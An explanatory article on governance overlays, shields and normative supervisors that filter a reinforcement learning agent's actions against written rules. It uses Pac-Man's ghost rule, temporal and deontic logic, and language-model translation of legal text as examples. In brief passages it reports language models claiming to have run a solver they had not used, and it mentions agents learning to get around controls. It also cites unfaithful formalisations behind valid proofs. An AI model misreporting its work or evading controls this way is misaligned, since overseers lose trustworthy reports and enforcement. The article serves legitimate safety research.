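# Governance overlays for reinforcement learning agents: rule enforcement, decision records and human feedback

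## What is a governance overlay, and why wrap one around a learned policy?

A governance overlay is a layer of software around a program that has learned by trial and error how to act. When the program proposes an action, the overlay checks it against written rules, allows or replaces it, and records what happened. People can read and edit the rules without changing the learned program. When someone corrects the system, the overlay can also turn the correction into a new rule or a signal for further training.

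"Governance overlay" is not a standard term, and searching the literature for it will turn up very little. Researchers have built such layers under names such as shields, governors and normative supervisors. A recent example is the "Runtime Governance Layer" of *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which sits between what a robot's agent proposes and what the robot does. It also handles rollback, human override and audit logs.

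### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A negative reward works as a punishment. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to find out which actions lead to high rewards, including rewards that come much later.

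The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R). S is the set of states and A gives the actions available in each state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

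The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 200 points five steps away adds about 118 points to the current return. A policy is the function the agent learns, which picks an action in each state. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

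Many methods reach a policy by way of Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Once it has good estimates, the policy is simple: in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning, the method behind the Pac-Man experiments below, improves the estimates after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

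The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is computed from the reward r just received and the best Q-value in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the newer one. Q-values rank every available action, so if something rules out the agent's first choice, its second choice is already known.

### A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

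In the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent steers a character through a maze. Each food pellet earns 10 points, and each step loses 1. Clearing the maze earns 500 points, while colliding with a ghost loses 500 and ends the game. After Pac-Man eats one of the two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a short time, and he can eat them for 200 points each. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) added a single rule to this game, which forbids eating ghosts.

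The rule against eating ghosts is trivial as ethics, but it makes a good test because it conflicts directly with the score. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues use a maze with 97 pellets and two ghosts, where the highest possible score is 2170 points. An agent that obeys the rule can score at most 1370, because it gives up the 800 points available for eating four ghosts, two for each power pellet. An agent that learns from the score alone therefore has an incentive to break the rule.

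Trained agents do break the rule against eating ghosts. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained two policies and ran each for 1000 games. The "hungry" policy could tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones. It averaged 1608 points and ate about 1.7 ghosts a game. The "safe" policy treated all ghosts alike, so it learned to avoid them. It averaged 1208 points and ate a ghost roughly once in fifteen games. Both won about 90% of the time. The safe policy mostly kept the rule, but only because it could not tell which ghosts were worth eating.

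Adding a penalty to the scores discourages the agent from eating ghosts, but it will still eat one when the alternative looks worse. Suppose eating a ghost carries a penalty of 300 points, so that the net result is −100. Eating it is still the better choice whenever avoiding it would lose the agent more than 100 points on average. A detour that raises the chance of losing the game by more than ten percentage points would do this, since 1000 points separate a win from a loss. A larger penalty makes such cases rarer. An overlay leaves the scores as they are and applies the rule separately.

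### What the overlay takes in and what it returns

An overlay can be written as a function:

overlay(h, a, N) = (a′, d, f)

Here h is the history of states and actions up to and including the current state, a is the proposed action, and N is the norm base, the set of rules in force. The function returns the action a′ that the agent executes, a decision record d, and an optional training signal f.

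Suppose Pac-Man stands in cell (2, 3) with a scared ghost in cell (2, 4), and the policy proposes to go north. The overlay finds that this move could lead Pac-Man to eat the ghost, which a rule forbids. It returns "west" instead and records the positions, the proposal, the rule and the replacement. The policy might receive a training penalty for the proposal, or no training signal.

The function takes the whole history because some rules need it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds after it is opened. Knowing only that the valve is open now is not enough to tell whether it may be closed. Real systems often produce only some of the three outputs. The shield in that paper, for instance, corrects actions and does not need to alter the reward.

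An overlay can act at three places in the loop, the first of which is before the policy chooses an action. Here the overlay checks every available action and passes on only the permitted ones, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. If the policy's preferred action is ruled out, it therefore takes its next-best permitted one. Neufeld and colleagues place their normative supervisor at this point, using a theorem prover to work out which actions are allowed. This approach requires a policy that can choose from a shortened list.

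The overlay can also check the policy's chosen action and replace it only if it breaks a rule. This suits a policy that outputs a single action without ranking the alternatives. But the overlay must then choose the replacement, and it may have no information about which actions help win the game. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both arrangements for their shields, which they compute in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment.

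The third place is training, where the overlay changes what the policy learns. Microsoft's *RL Training Governance with Violation Penalties* is a design record for software that trains agents. In it, a wrapper around the training environment subtracts a penalty from the reward for each rule violation. The stated concern is that training without such a wrapper could reward violations that help to finish the task, and could produce agents that learn to get around the controls. The three places can be combined. For example, a shield can also block actions during training, so that the agent never tries unsafe ones while it explores. Neufeld also mentions interfering with the agent's observations, but settles on the choice of action as the most direct place to intervene.

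### The case for keeping rules and goals apart

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, published by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues in 2026, gives the fullest argument against training one policy both to win the game and to respect the rule. The mistake, which they call the "flattening problem", is that designers put the agent's goals, the norms on its conduct and the way to combine the two into a single function. They list four consequences, and Pac-Man can illustrate each one.

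The first problem is opacity. If a trained Pac-Man turns away from a ghost, its Q-values do not show whether it did so because of the rule or because a pellet lay the other way. The second is brittleness, since a norm that exists only as a tendency in the policy may fail in a maze unlike the training mazes. The third is what they call a "contestability deficit". Someone who thinks the rule should cover only blue ghosts has no written rule to object to or edit. The fourth is verification. An auditor has to examine all of a flattened policy to check that it obeys the rule, because no smaller part contains the rule.

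The third point is the easiest to demonstrate. Neufeld and colleagues changed the rule to protect only the blue ghost and ran it with the same trained policy. If the rule had been part of the reward, they would have had to retrain the policy. The other three points rest mostly on reasoning. Jahn and colleagues illustrate their architecture, GRACE, with an imagined AI therapist that must weigh a patient's privacy against a risk of self-harm. They point to two proof-of-concept implementations and leave systematic evaluation to future work.

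Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, reach a similar diagnosis from philosophy. They examine a Pac-Man agent that learned its constraint from demonstrations of good play. Its learned rewards combined game points with a strong negative weight, about −0.97, on eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this mixture measures neither success in the game nor morality, so there is no principled basis for calling any resulting behaviour moral. They add that the only justification available for such an agent's action is that it maximised the reward, and that this is hardly a justification.

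However, they would rather give morality its own reward function, or better, several, one for each moral consideration. This also separates norms from goals and needs no outer layer, so the argument for separation does not by itself show that the rules belong outside the policy. An overlay is preferable because of what happens after training. If training combines the separate reward functions into one policy, that policy is as hard to interpret as before, but a rule in a norm base can still be inspected when the agent acts.

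An overlay makes only part of the system readable. It can show why the agent did not go north, but not why the policy chose that direction in the first place.

### The policy inside stays the same

Jahn and colleagues describe their layers as working without modifying the agent inside. This is the main attraction of an outer layer, but it also leads to the main objection. With an overlay around the hungry Pac-Man, the Q-values for chasing scared ghosts are still high, so the policy keeps steering towards them until the overlay stops it at the last cell. If someone switches the overlay off, or if it mistakes a scared ghost for a normal one, the old behaviour returns.

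An overlay has practical drawbacks even when it works perfectly. Neufeld acknowledges that filtering actions interferes with existing plans without creating compliant ones, and that it can prevent only actions that are immediately problematic. For example, a policy that does not know about the rule can walk Pac-Man into a corridor between two scared ghosts, where every move breaks the rule and the filter has no compliant action to select.

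One partial answer is for the overlay to look further ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, and their shields forbid any action after which disaster could become unavoidable. This requires a model of how the environment behaves, which the simple filter mostly does without. The other partial answer is to train the policy on the rule as well. Neufeld tried both filtering and training, found each effective but flawed, and recommends using them together.

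The objection is therefore correct about what the agent has learned to prefer, meaning the actions its Q-values favour. An overlay governs only what the agent does. That may be enough for Pac-Man, but it gives weaker assurance when the policy is capable enough to find routes that the rules do not cover. An overlay that depends little on the policy's inner workings does have a practical advantage, because it can stay in place when developers replace the policy with a better one.

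### Governors before learned policies

Separate checking layers were in use before reinforcement learning adopted them. Arkin's ethical governor, a 2009 Georgia Institute of Technology design for armed military robots, sat between a robot's behaviour controller and its actuators. It was named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the machine within safe limits. The ethical governor allowed a lethal action only if the action violated no active prohibition and at least one active obligation required it. Otherwise it suppressed the action and reported which constraints had failed, and the robot continued its mission.

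That design already had much of what a modern overlay contains. Each constraint was a data record with a logical formula, a plain-language description, its origin and an on/off switch. The design kept the laws of war in a long-term store that nobody could change without special two-key permission, and the rules for each mission in a short-term store. It also assumed that the robot could reliably distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else. An overlay today makes the same kind of assumption when it relies on its own reading of the state, and good rules cannot make up for a wrong reading.

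The roboticist Alan Winfield used simulation instead of a list of prohibitions. His "consequence engine" runs alongside the robot's controller. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, it simulates about 30 possible next actions every half second and inhibits those with bad outcomes. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) added an ethical rule. If a human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the human, even at some risk to itself.

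They tested this with small robots, one of which played the human and headed for a virtual hole. The robot with the engine intercepted it every time. When they added a second "human", the robot rescued one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, although there was time to save one (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models part 2*). The videos showed it dithering, setting off towards one and then turning when it detected the other. Winfield had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between them. Each check was sound at the time, but the resulting sequence of actions often saved neither, which is another reason to let an overlay see the history.

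Shields use formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Bloem and others proposed automatically computing a shield from a required safety property and attaching it to a running system. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that learn. Their procedure starts from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen over time. To write "Do not eat ghosts" in that form, someone first has to define eating a ghost in terms of positions and moves.

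## How are ethical rules written so that a program can check them?

The Pac-Man program works with the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and five actions (north, south, east, west and stop). It has no variable for "eating", so to write "do not eat ghosts", a designer needs one norm that imposes the prohibition and others that define which moves break it.

### Norms that command and norms that define

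Regulative norms state what is obligatory, prohibited or permitted. Neufeld writes an obligation as O(A | B), meaning "A is obligatory when B holds". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so F(A | B) equals O(¬A | B), where ¬ means "not". An action is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it. A strong permission is usually an exception to a prohibition, such as "Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost". An agent cannot violate a permission, because it is free not to do what is permitted.

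Constitutive norms have the form "in context C, X counts as Y". For Pac-Man, moving north counts as eating the ghost when the ghost is scared and in range to the north. Such definitions also make a norm base easier to understand. In Neufeld's example, a ban on opening a certain file does not by itself show why opening it is forbidden. The reason is clear if the norm base forbids violating patient privacy and includes a constitutive norm that opening the file counts as doing so.

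"In range" also needs a definition, because Pac-Man cannot know where the ghosts will move. Neufeld and colleagues take a cautious approach and count an action as eating a ghost if it could reasonably lead to that. A ghost is in range to the north if it is at most one step away from the cell north of Pac-Man. In the earlier example, with Pac-Man at (2, 3) and the scared ghost at (2, 4), this rules out moving north. The matching definition for "stop" rules out standing still, because the ghost might walk into him. East, west and south remain allowed. A less cautious designer could permit stopping by changing its definition and leaving the prohibition as it is.

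### The ghost rule in defeasible deontic logic

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligations. In a defeasible logic, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Neufeld and colleagues combine the two and run the result on a theorem prover called SPINdle. They give the prover a theory made of these parts:

| Part | What it does | Pac-Man example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | States what is true now | pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4), scared |
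| Strict rule (→) | Its conclusion always follows | pacman(2,3), ghost(2,4) → inNorthRange |
| Defeasible rule (⇒) | Its conclusion follows unless a contrary rule prevents it | ⇒ O(¬eat) |
| Defeater (⇝) | Blocks a contrary conclusion without proving its own | ⇝ O(eat) |
| Priority (>) | Settles which of two clashing rules wins | prohibition > permission |

The prohibition has nothing to the left of its arrow, so it applies in every state. One more rule connects it to the available moves:

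scared, inNorthRange, O(¬eat) ⇒ O(¬north)

If moving north counts as eating the ghost, a ban on eating the ghost also bans moving north. Neufeld and colleagues make both this rule and the ban defeasible.

An obligation is proved if some strict or defeasible rule for it applies, meaning that all the rule's conditions are proved, and every rule for the opposite either fails to apply or is overridden by a stronger applicable rule. An obligation that follows from facts and strict rules alone needs no further test. In this example, the strict rule derives inNorthRange from the facts. The prohibition gives O(¬eat) because no rule supports eating. All three conditions for O(¬north) then hold and no rule opposes it, so the supervisor removes "north" from the list of actions.

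To allow eating the blue ghost, the designer only needs to add the defeater ⇝ O(eat(blue)). The prohibition still applies to the blue ghost, but it does not outrank the defeater, so the prover can no longer establish O(¬eat(blue)). The ban on moving towards the blue ghost depended on that conclusion, so it no longer holds either. The original rule is unchanged and still prohibits eating the orange ghost. If the designer later ranks the prohibition above the defeater, the prover can establish O(¬eat(blue)) again. When two defeasible rules conflict and neither has priority, the prover establishes neither conclusion.

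According to Neufeld's dissertation, the time needed to compute all of a theory's conclusions grows in proportion to the theory's size, and SPINdle handles theories with thousands of rules in under three seconds. That would still be slow for a game, so the supervisor generates new range rules for the current positions instead of listing them for the whole maze.

This version of the logic mostly ignores time. It covers duties that apply at each moment while some condition holds, such as wearing a helmet while cycling. Neufeld leaves out duties with a deadline.

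### Rules about sequences and deadlines

Linear temporal logic describes sequences of steps. At each step, the labelling function supplies the facts that hold, such as "eat" when Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost. Besides the usual "and" (∧) and "not", the logic has four operators:

- ○φ: φ holds at the next step
- ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later step
- □φ: φ holds now and at every later step
- φ U ψ: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step until then

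The original logic assumes that traces never end. A version for finite traces, usually written LTLf, fits games and tasks that do. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, use it to write each norm as a violation condition, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. For "do not eat ghosts" the condition is short:

◇eat

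They also add a "hungry" norm, under which Pac-Man must eat a ghost before his score reaches 100. Filling in their general pattern for duties with a deadline gives this violation condition:

◇(score0 ∧ (¬eat U score100))

The formula for a violation of the hungry norm is true if, from a point where the score is 0, Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score reaches 100. If the game ends at 60 points, the deadline never arrives and there is no violation. Published results suggest that this happens often. One agent, trained on the hungry norm and the ban together using deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network), broke the hungry norm in about 41% of games and ate an average of only 0.09 ghosts per game. In about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor broke the hungry norm, which is possible under this formula only if the game ends before the deadline. A rule that requires eating a ghost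 in every game needs a different formula.

### From formula to automaton

To check a formula while the agent is running, software converts it into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the labels one step at a time. The automaton for ◇eat has two states, "fine" and "violated", and moves to "violated" when it reads the label "eat". The hungry norm needs three states:

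| Current state | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | score is 0, no ghost eaten | Waiting |
| Waiting | no ghost eaten, score below 100 | Waiting |
| Waiting | ghost eaten, score below 100 | Idle |
| Waiting | score reaches 100 | Violated |

To enforce a deadline, an overlay can store the current state of each norm's automaton and update it at every step, instead of keeping the full history.

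The points for eating a ghost normally take the score past 100 in the same step. If the labelling function reports both facts together, the formula in the last row is true and the automaton records a violation, even though Pac-Man ate the ghost in time. To prevent this, the label for eating has to arrive one step before the label for the score.

An automaton that reaches the "violated" state stays there and cannot detect a second violation, so Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler reset it. After a missed deadline or a single forbidden act, it returns to its initial state. If a norm stays in force for a period, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the agent can break the norm again at the next step. When the automata are added to the agent's state, the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of norms.

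### Why temporal logic alone is a poor language for obligations

Neufeld shows that no formula can express an obligation directly. This includes □p ("p always holds") as a formula for "p is obligatory". Suppose some formula for "p is obligatory" were true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every trace, including those that comply with the obligation. The formula and its negation would then both be true of the same trace, which is impossible.

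The proof leaves open a more modest use of the logic, describing the traces that comply. For "p is obligatory when q", the description is □(q → p), "whenever q holds, p holds". This may be enough for a runtime check, but exceptions, conflicts and duties triggered by a violation all cause difficulties.

Exceptions and conflicts have to be written into the rules' conditions. A ban on eating ghosts with an exception for blue ones becomes a ban on eating ghosts that are not blue. If two norms clash, the weaker one gets an extra condition that switches it off whenever the stronger one applies. This works, but each new exception requires rewriting older formulas, which is slow and error-prone for something like a traffic code. Neufeld automates the process by running every combination of labels through the deontic prover and forbidding those that involve a violation. In one example, electricity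 must be saved when a room is empty, and having the lights off counts as saving it. The output is □¬(on ∧ empty). Because n labels have 2ⁿ combinations, 20 labels require about a million runs of the prover, although only once, before training.

Duties that arise only after another duty is broken are harder. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and the standard example is the "gentle murder" paradox, in which you must not murder, but if you do, you must do it gently. In Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler's version, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but if he eats one, he must stop for a turn.

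Under the two norms, Pac-Man should never eat a ghost, but should stop if he does. Two ways of combining these norms into a single formula fail to capture this meaning. A formula that accepts only traces in which he breaks no norm makes the duty to stop redundant, because that duty never arises. A formula that also accepts traces in which he makes up for each violation makes the ban redundant, because he can eat every ghost as long as he stops afterwards. Neufeld proves both results for norms that do not interact with others.

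Treating the second duty as an exception to the first does not work either, as *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) shows with a set of rules for holiday cottages. A cottage must have no fence, any fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. A fence of any colour is acceptable by the sea, but a white fence inland still breaks the rules, even though it is better than a red one.

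Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give each norm its own violation condition and penalty. An agent that eats a ghost and then stops breaks one norm, while an agent that eats a ghost and carries on breaks two. The formulas only detect violations, and penalties set outside the logic determine how serious each one is relative to the others.

### The labels have to be right

Every method described so far assumes the labels are given. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could supply the labels. In Pac-Man the game software stores the ghosts' positions, but a robot or a car has to infer such facts from sensors.

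*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accurate sensor still produces many false reports. An agent moves around an office of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Its sensor reports a machine on 99% of visits to those two cells and on 1% of visits to the others. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the cells, the 200 visits to machines produce 198 correct reports and the other 10,600 produce 106 false ones, so only about 65% of the reports are correct.

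The same arithmetic applies to an overlay. If "edible ghost in range" is as rare as a coffee machine and the detector is as accurate, about one block in three will be a mistake, and one real case in a hundred will get through. Parac and colleagues keep the probability instead of rounding it to yes or no, and their agents did about as well as agents given hand-written task descriptions. However, their method helps an agent learn a task, while an overlay must either block an action or let it through. Someone has to choose how probable a violation must be before the overlay blocks the action, and the right threshold depends on whether a missed violation or a needless block does more harm.

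Labels can also match events they weren't meant to describe. A labelling function that covers only states cannot record an action such as cutting wood, so Neufeld describes the action by its effect, with the agent at a tree in one step and at a pile of wood in the next. But an agent that walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying fits the same description, so a ban on cutting would block that move too.

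### From legal text to formal rules

Someone also has to turn the original text into formal rules. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. They tested whether language models could do this work on part of an Australian consumer code for telecoms companies, for which experts had written 52 rules. One of their best configurations, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training, produced 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule. That is 80% of the model's rules and 69% of the experts' rules.

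The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but their vocabulary was inconsistent. Where the experts used one term for "resolvable within 15 days", the models invented several, and a prover treats differently named terms as unrelated facts. The models also mishandled cross-references. The code permits a company to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for that compliance but never used it when they formalised those clauses, so the permission could never take effect. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

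Even a better model would face disagreement among experts about the correct encoding. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently put the same provisions of Australian copyright law into defeasible deontic logic. Only about 3% of their rules agreed, even allowing for differences in wording. After the coders settled on a shared list of terms, agreement on rules rose to between 26% and 53%.

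Much of the difficulty comes from assumptions that legal text leaves unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular statements follow from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". Lawyers would normally conclude that the recipient may use it only for the purposes stated in the agreement, but logically this follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 changed from "follows" to "undetermined". Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels.

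Wang and colleagues then had five language models translate the clauses into logic for an automated solver. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as translator, the solver's answers were right 74.5% of the time. The other four models scored between 42% and 60%, while always guessing the most common label would score 48%. Claude did better, at 83%, when it judged the translated clauses itself instead of using the solver. They found that models doing this often reported results as if they had run the solver, and relied on assumptions that the clauses did not contain, which in an overlay would mean enforcing rules that nobody wrote.

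A solver cannot catch errors in translating a rule into logic, because it checks only what follows from the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 problems and found valid proofs built on unfaithful translations. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that needs no correct translation to compare against. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a formal tool tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, the rules that failed this check had drifted from their original meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. The check misses errors when the model misreads a rule the same way both times.

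Results are much better for rules with known correct answers. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models turn US tax forms into executable code. They ran the code on completed tax returns and had the model rewrite any function that produced a wrong value. They then tested the code on 51 separate returns prepared by accountants. With OpenAI's GPT-6, code from a single pass got 95% of the returns right, and the repaired code got all of them right. Letting GPT-6 debug its own code against the practice returns also reached 100%, so much of the improvement came from having examples with known answers. A rule such as "Do not harm the patient" has no equivalent to the correct value for each box on a tax form, though a team could write test cases for it and debate the disputed ones.

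Norms can also come from examples instead of text. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) notes that people often have to write norms by hand, and that listing every exception is even harder. The thesis presents an algorithm that extracts, from a set of past decisions, the reasons that switch a norm off and the reasons that switch it back on. Alcaraz measures how accurately these reasons reproduce the decisions in several datasets, compared with a standard classifier. A high score shows that the reasons fit the decisions, but if the decisions were biased, the extracted exceptions will be too.

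## How does the overlay stop a forbidden action?

An overlay determines which actions to allow from a set of rules and the labels for the current state. The normative supervisor for Pac-Man checks only the next step. Shields also compute in advance which states lead to rule violations later.

### A car approaching a cliff

Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff on a road divided into cells. In each step it can speed up by one, hold its speed or slow down by one, and then it moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. The only rule is not to go over the edge. The car has a speed of 4, and there are 10 free cells ahead of it.

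A check that covers only the next move allows the car to hold its speed at 4 for two steps, which leaves 6 free cells after the first step and 2 after the second. The check raises an alarm only then, when even braking would move the car forward 3 cells and over the edge.

The braking distance determines when the overlay has to act. A car at speed 4 that brakes each step moves another 3, 2 and 1 cells before it stops, so it needs 6 free cells. At speed v, it needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells. If the car has 10 free cells, holding its speed at 4 leaves 6, just enough to stop. Speeding up to 5 leaves 5, but the car would then need 10. A shield therefore blocks speeding up when the car is 10 cells from the edge, and in the next step it permits only braking.

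Alshiekh and colleagues use the cliff as an example, but without these numbers. They use the term "winning region" for the states from which the agent can always stay safe. For the car, these are the states with enough free cells for its speed. A shield's only purpose is to keep the agent inside this region.

### Computing a shield

Most rules have no formula like the one for braking distance, so software has to find the winning region. It needs a safety automaton and a coarse model of the environment. The automaton works like the ones for the ghost rules and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule. The model describes what can happen after each action. It can leave out details irrelevant to the rule, but it must include every possible outcome that is relevant.

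Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litres flow out every second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The policy has to learn to run the heater cheaply within these rules.

The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment:

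1. The software pairs every state of the automaton with every state of the model. These pairs are the positions of the game. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses what happens within the limits of the model, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
2. It then finds the losing positions by working backwards, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe. It starts with the positions where the agent has already broken the rule. It adds every position from which the environment can force the agent into one of these, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The remaining positions form the winning region.
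3. In each winning position, the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent in the winning region whatever the environment does.

The game for the water tank has 602 positions. The finished shield never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. The limits of 93 and 4 litres follow from the rules and the model together and are not written into the rules themselves.

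The shield blocks an action even if the bad outcome is unlikely, because the game allows for the worst the environment could do. Under that assumption, it blocks as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which taking the action would risk breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. Other shields use probabilities and tolerate a small risk, which is necessary when no action is completely safe.

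Worst-case reasoning can still be too cautious. The ghosts in Pac-Man move at random, but a shield of this kind would have to assume that scared ghosts might close in on Pac-Man from both sides. It might then block all the power pellets, because eating a pellet makes the ghosts edible.

At run time, the shield only has to track its current position in the game and look up the permitted actions. The computation beforehand took two seconds or less in the cases Alshiekh and colleagues timed, but their models were tiny. For a simulated car driving around a block, for example, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

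They also tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The rules required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and forbade it to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The policy learned from screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers from the game's simulator. The submarine never broke either rule, and its score did not drop. A shield can therefore work from a few facts, if those facts are correct, even when the policy uses raw images.

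### Before or after the policy chooses

Pac-Man is again in cell (2, 3), with a scared ghost in cell (2, 4). Suppose the policy's Q-values are 310 for north, 240 for west, 225 for east, 200 for stop and 190 for south. North and stop both break the rule against eating ghosts.

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses. Here the list is west, east and south, and the policy takes west. A post-posed shield replaces north after the policy proposes it. In the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, so Pac-Man might go south, the worst of the three.

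The two placements can give the same result. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shielded policy as one that always picks an action the shield allows, and picks the original policy's action whenever the shield allows it. The definition does not specify what happens when the shield rejects the original choice. With Q-learning, the shield can choose the remaining action with the highest Q-value, here west, and the outcome is then the same as with a preemptive shield.

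Shield placement matters more when the policy does not rank its actions or the learning software cannot accept a shortened list of actions. According to Könighofer and colleagues, several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a preemptive shield easy to add. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, even after the policy has finished training.

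The weak point of a post-posed shield is the action it substitutes for the forbidden one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. A fixed action is the simplest option, but it takes no account of the task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes more generally that a post-posed shield may force the agent into safe but poor behaviour in dangerous situations.

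Alshiekh and colleagues found that the way a shield replaces unsafe actions affects what the agent learns. They let an agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. In a grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that submitted three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones found the best route. Agents that submitted a single action learned a worse route.

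With a post-posed shield, training must also keep track of which action was executed. If the shield changes north to west and the algorithm credits the resulting points to north, the Q-value for north will be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Könighofer and colleagues both advise learning from the action the agent executed.

### When actions are quantities

A list of permitted actions works when there are only a few to choose from. A robot chooses quantities, such as a steering angle or the power of a motor, so it has infinitely many possible actions. The usual counterpart here is projection, in which the overlay replaces a forbidden action a with the nearest permitted one:

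a′ = the permitted action b with the smallest ‖b − a‖²

Suppose a robot arm has two motors whose combined power must not exceed 10 units, and the policy asks for 8 and 6. The nearest permitted pair is 6 and 4, but even this small change may have a large effect. If the first motor needs 8 units to hold a load, the arm will drop it, while the more distant pair 8 and 2 would have held it.

Projection still requires looking ahead, since the set of permitted actions has to exclude those that lead to trouble later. This set is harder to compute when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) argues that real robots need safety rules of this kind, and uses a shield that checks the agent's actions and adjusts them to comply.

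Some norms do not have a clear boundary to project onto. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name fairness, privacy and social acceptability as examples. Instead of a yes-or-no test, they give each norm a score, which is negative when an action violates the norm and more negative the worse the violation is. Their filter then chooses the action b that minimises

‖b − a‖² + ηΨ(b)

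Here a is the action the policy proposes, Ψ(b) is the sum of the violations, weighted by importance, and η sets how strongly the filter corrects them. The first term keeps the action close to the proposal, and the second moves it towards compliance.

They describe the correction as only as large as necessary to restore acceptable behaviour, but the formula does not ensure that it is large enough. Suppose the norm is a speed limit of 50 and the policy proposes 57. With η = 6, the formula gives 54, which is still too fast. With η = 14, it gives exactly 50. But if the policy proposes 80, the same η = 14 only brings the speed down to 73, because for this norm the formula never subtracts more than η/2. A graduated correction is therefore a penalty on actions, not a hard constraint. That may suit a norm such as fairness, where small shortfalls are tolerable, but it does not suit a ban.

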